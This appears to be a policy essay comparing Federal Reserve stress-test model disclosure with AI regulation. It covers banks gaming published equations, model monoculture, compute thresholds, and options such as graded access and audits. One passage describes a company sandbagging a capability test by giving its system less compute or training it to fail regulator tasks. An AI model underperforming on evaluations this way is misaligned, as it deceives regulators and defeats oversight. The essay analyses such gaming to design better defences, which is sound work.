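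Suppose a bank has $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets and $120 billion of common equity, a ratio of 12%. The models project that this ratio will fall to a low of 9%, and the bank plans to pay $6 billion in dividends, or 0.6% of its risk-weighted assets. Its buffer is the projected fall of 3 percentage points plus the 0.6% for dividends, or 3.6%. Adding the basic minimum of 4.5% brings the requirement to 8.1%, or $81 billion. If the Fed revises an equation and the projected loss shrinks by $5 billion, the bank needs only $76 billion, although it is no safer. The bank has no incentive to lower the projected loss further once the buffer reaches its floor of 2.5%.

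### The case for publishing

From 2019 the Fed told banks how it had structured its models and which variables mattered most, but it didn't tell them enough to calculate their own results. In December 2024 trade associations for the banks sued the Fed. American agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before adopting it, and the associations argued that the Fed should do the same with its models and scenarios. Their argument is a good one, because a coefficient that adds $5 billion to a bank's requirement has the same effect as a rule that adds it directly.

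The Fed promised that same month to disclose the models. Michael Barr, a Fed governor who became head of bank supervision in 2022, says in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025) that it did so partly in anticipation of the lawsuit. The two sides then asked the court to pause the case while the Fed prepared its proposal, according to PwC's *Our Take* (2025).

The Fed issued the proposal in October 2025, over Barr's dissent. It published its models' equations, variables and coefficients, along with each model's limitations and the alternatives staff had considered. It also offered to take comments every year on the scenarios and on any "material" change to a model. A change is material if it could move one bank's ratio after the imagined recession by 0.2 percentage points, or the average by 0.1. For the bank above, 0.2 points is $2 billion. Staff could still make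 smaller changes without inviting comments first, and four changes of 0.09 points in the same direction would move the average by 0.36. The Fed would identify these smaller changes in its yearly documentation.

Aiken and colleagues expect publication to make the tests fairer, bring in corrections from academics and analysts, and help investors judge each bank's risks. They also expect banks to plan better. A bank considering expanding into credit cards, for example, could work out in advance how much capital the new loans would require. Without the equations, it might decide not to lend at all. Leitner and Williams (2023) argue formally in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* that secrecy discourages gaming but can also discourage investment that would benefit society.

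Outsiders have found errors in published models such as FUND and *AI 2027*, but none of them faced a capital requirement that depended on the result.

### The case against

Suppose a model contains ten mistakes, each of which changes a bank's projected loss by $1 billion. Five make the loss too high and five make it too low, so the total happens to be right. The bank reports only the five that make it too high. The Fed confirms that all five are mistakes and fixes them, which leaves the projected loss $5 billion too low. *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025), which lists ten objections to the plan, calls this a one-way ratchet. Comments from academics could offset some of this, but few academics have as much time or money to spend on commenting as a large bank.

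Barr also expects banks to game the published equations. Suppose the equations project a 4% loss on each of two kinds of loan, but a bank knows from its own records that the second kind would lose 8%. Borrowers pay more interest on the second kind because it is riskier. If the bank moves $50 billion from the first kind to the second, its projected loss stays at $2 billion while the loss it should expect rises to $4 billion.

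His real example is from the late 2010s, when some banks bought "macro hedges", short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. In a real downturn, the banks would have had to keep renewing them at prohibitive prices. Gaming is therefore a real problem, but these banks did it while the full equations were secret, because they only needed to know roughly what the Fed's recession would look like. Supervisors eventually dealt with the hedges, so their freedom to use judgement may have protected the test more than secrecy did.

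Barr also worries that yearly consultations will make the models slow to change. He cites the official stress tests of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two giant American mortgage companies that the government had to rescue in 2008. He says those tests became formulaic and missed the growing risks before the financial crisis.

Another danger is that banks will stop building good models of their own and copy the Fed's, which Barr calls a "model monoculture". Bernanke raised the same concern in 2013 as Fed chair. As a simplified example, suppose ten banks each use their own model, and each model independently has a 10% chance of a serious blind spot. On average one bank has a blind spot, and the chance that five or more do is about one in 600. If all ten use the same model, the average is still one, but there is a 10% chance that all ten have the blind spot.

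Fed staff concede that publishing the models could contribute to a monoculture and delay changes to them while risks build up. The same proposal drops a requirement for banks to document how they make their own projections, which staff expect to save each affected bank more than 10,000 pages on average. Supervisors can still ask for such documents, but they are now less likely to alert a bank that neglects its own models.

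Barr's most concrete estimate is that projected capital would have been about $115 billion, or one percentage point, higher if the Fed had used its new credit, market and operational risk models in 2024 or 2025. In its proposal, the Fed presented changes to its income model as largely offsetting this increase. Barr doubts the offset will last, because the income model relies on banks' own estimates, which they now have a reason to make more optimistic. But the Fed proposed the changes behind the $115 billion before anyone had commented, so his objection is to the new equations and would apply equally if they were secret.

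### What the Fed did next

Bloomberg Government's *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams* (2026) reports that the Fed settled its 2026 scenarios in February and called them substantially similar to October's. *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests* reports that revisions made the market shock milder for some mortgage-backed securities and commodities. The Federal Reserve (2026) said it wanted to give similar assets similar shocks and make the scenario more plausible. That may well be true, but a gradual, one-way easing of the tests would look the same at this stage, since each step would come with a sensible reason.

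The Fed also froze every bank's buffer until 2027. Michelle Bowman, who now heads bank supervision, wanted to use public comments to correct the models before calculating new buffers. Barr had predicted that consultation would make the tests stagnate. He objected that the freeze left buffers at "outdated levels" (Barr 2026, *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*).

The freeze may not have helped the banks, though. *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that their total capital fell by less in the June 2026 test than in any year since the 2020 reform. Buffers based on that test would probably have been lower on average than the frozen ones. Only banks whose own risks had grown since the previous test gained from the freeze.

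The board adopted the final rules by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*), with Barr voting against. The rules largely follow the 2025 proposal, according to 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. From 2028 the Fed will also average each bank's two latest results. It expects the changes to make requirements about 50% less volatile without materially altering their overall level.

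That 50% is easy to check for the averaging. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be a bank's results in three successive years. The first average is (x₁ + x₂)/2 and the second is (x₂ + x₃)/2, so the requirement changes by

(x₃ − x₁)/2

Without averaging, the bank's requirement would have changed by x₃ − x₂. If the results vary independently around a constant level, averaging exactly halves the typical change. The drawback is that when a bank suddenly takes on more risk, its requirement reflects only half of the increase in the first year.

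Parts of the design make gaming harder. The 2025 proposal moved the date on which the Fed measures banks' balance sheets from 31 December to 30 September, so that banks see the next scenario only after that date. For trading positions, the Fed picks a day from the preceding year and normally announces it afterwards, so a bank has to look safe all year to be sure of looking safe on that day. Under the final rules, banks with large trading operations also face two market shocks, and only the worse result counts. None of this stops a bank from exploiting the equations, which it can study at any time.

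Barr would stop using stress tests to set capital requirements. The Fed would instead set buffers by ordinary regulation and use the tests to look for weaknesses, with models and scenarios that it could keep private and change quickly. He admits that requirements would then fit individual banks less well. Christopher Appel of Better Markets, a think tank that favours stricter financial regulation, also wants the Fed to stop using the test to set capital. In effect, both accept that a secret model is much easier to defend when it only guides supervisors' questions than when it determines how much capital a bank must hold.

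### AI rules that depend on a number

AI laws use models and thresholds in different ways. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, asks developers to model the serious risks of their most advanced systems and estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, rely mainly on safety frameworks that companies write themselves. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

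| Rule | What the public or officials see | What a developer could gain |
|---|---|---|
| EU compute threshold, 10^25 operations | Developers notify the European Commission | Fewer duties if it trains just below the line |
| EU Code of Practice | Full risk reports go to the EU's AI Office; the public gets summaries where these help to assess or reduce the risk | A lower estimate, by choosing favourable assumptions |
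| SB 53 | A public safety framework, and a public report with each new frontier model that summarises its risk assessments | Fewer duties below 10^26 operations; freedom to set its own danger thresholds |
| RAISE Act | A public safety framework; the state receives incident reports | Similar freedom over its framework |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators work inside AI companies | Permission to continue, if its systems score low enough |

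Compute thresholds are the easiest to game, because everyone knows the formula. Suppose a developer plans a training run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations. At the pace of algorithmic progress cited in the *GATE* paper, the developer could wait five to ten weeks and train an equally good model with 10^26. A bank gains a little from each dollar of projected loss it avoids, but a developer gains only if it gets under the threshold, so evasion should be most common just below it.

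Lawmakers have closed some of the gaps. SB 53 counts the compute used for later fine-tuning, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. The European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training compute falls below 10^25 floating-point operations. That power makes the rule harder to game but also less predictable, the same problem the banks complained about.

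Under the Code of Practice and the state laws, the company being regulated also does the modelling, whereas banks cannot choose the Fed's equations. In the invented three-step attack discussed earlier, assuming that the steps were independent cut the estimated yearly damage from $36.5 million to $12.5 million. A company that had promised to stay below $20 million would pass only if it assumed independence. Someone who read only a summary would probably never learn whether the company had made that assumption. Secrecy about the formula does less to prevent gaming here than in banking, because it hides the formula from outsiders but not from the company.

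A limit on capability growth would come closest to a stress test, because what a company may do would depend directly on a measured number. It would also give companies, which now compete for high scores on AI tests, a reason to want low ones. Suppose a law lets AI's time horizon no more than double in a year, from 10 hours to 20, and a company's new system has a true time horizon of 30 hours. The company could give the system less computing time per task during the test and report 18 hours, or train it to do badly on the kinds of task that the regulator uses. Past test results would be a poor guide to how common this would be, because companies had no reason to do it before.

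A regulator could use some of the Fed's defences. It could publish how it measures the horizon but keep the tasks secret until after the test. It could also choose the test date at random, run each system under two sets of conditions, and count the higher score. It would also need to avoid the Fed's monoculture problem. If every company relied on the same two hacking benchmarks that SaferAI's models use, they might all neglect AI's ability to deceive people, which neither benchmark measures.

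### Dangerous numbers and private data

Stress-test equations are valuable to banks but of little use to criminals, whereas a model of catastrophic AI risk can be useful to the people whose attacks it describes. If it gives attackers an 80% chance of passing the first step, 10% for the second and 70% for the third, attackers can see that they should spend their effort on the second step, and defenders can see that they should protect it. Publication may help defenders more than attackers when the weakness is a software flaw that a company can fix within weeks. But a weakness in how laboratories screen orders for dangerous biological materials could take years to fix, and attackers would have the information all that time.

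Company data is a separate problem, because the main risk of publishing it is that competitors will benefit. Unlike AI regulators, the Fed requires about 35 large banks and similar firms to file detailed reports, some of them covering individual loans. The Fed estimates that these reports take about 758,000 hours a year, or the work of roughly 11 full-time employees at each firm. They let the Fed estimate its equations from data that no bank would volunteer. AI companies mostly decide for themselves what to reveal about how much of their research is done by AI, as Anthropic's redactions from METR's report showed.

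Even the Fed withholds the individual loan records behind the coefficients it publishes, so outsiders can run its models but not re-estimate them. They could find a mistake in a formula, but probably not a data error like the bad Uzbek figures in the Kotz study, which critics found because they could remove one country at a time from the data.

### Four ways to hold something back

Under graded access, the public might get the method and the final estimate, approved researchers might run the whole model on a secure computer, and regulators might see everything. This keeps a dangerous number from most people while letting several experts check it. But somebody has to approve the researchers, and some people who found problems in earlier work would not have been obvious choices. Thomas Herndon was a graduate student when he found the spreadsheet error in Reinhart and Rogoff's work, and titotal,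 who criticized the *AI 2027* model in detail, writes under a pseudonym. If the company controls the list, it can also leave out its critics.

Delayed release lets everyone examine a model eventually. The Fed already publishes its staff's economic forecasts after about five years. How well delay protects a secret depends on how fast the secret goes out of date. The Fed planned to use mostly the same stress-test models in 2026 as in 2025, so banks could still have learned nearly everything from the old equations if they were published a year late. AI models change so fast that a year's delay would protect a company's plans fairly well, but critics would then be checking a model that its builders had already replaced. Delayed release also doesn't help a government that has to make a decision before the model is published.

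Independent auditors can see the sensitive material immediately and publish only their conclusions. They are well placed to answer factual questions, such as whether the code matches the description or whether a company entered its own test results correctly. Their opinion on a disputed growth curve is just another judgement, and readers can't see the evidence behind it. The terms of the audit also matter. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under an agreement that gave OpenAI's staff approval over the published summary. A regulator could instead choose the auditor, pay the fee from a levy on the industry and forbid companies to edit the findings, though auditors would still need the company's cooperation to understand the material.

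A modeller can also publish the method but withhold the sensitive values, perhaps replacing them with made-up numbers so that the code still runs. Outsiders could then find many of the bugs that earlier critics found. For example, anyone who reads FUND's farming equation can see that it breaks down at 1.6°C. But they couldn't tell how much the flaw matters without knowing how often the model draws values near that point.

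Leaving out one value may not even keep it secret. In the three-step attack above, the overall chance of success is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.7, or 5.6%. If the modeller publishes that total and the figures for the first and third steps, anyone can recover the missing one:

0.056 / (0.8 × 0.7) = 0.1

To hide the figure for one step, the modeller has to withhold a second figure or give the total only as a wide range, such as 1–20%. With a wide range, readers can't check the estimate closely. If the modeller withholds a second figure instead, readers can check only the product of the two missing numbers, and an attacker learns that at least one of those steps is hard.
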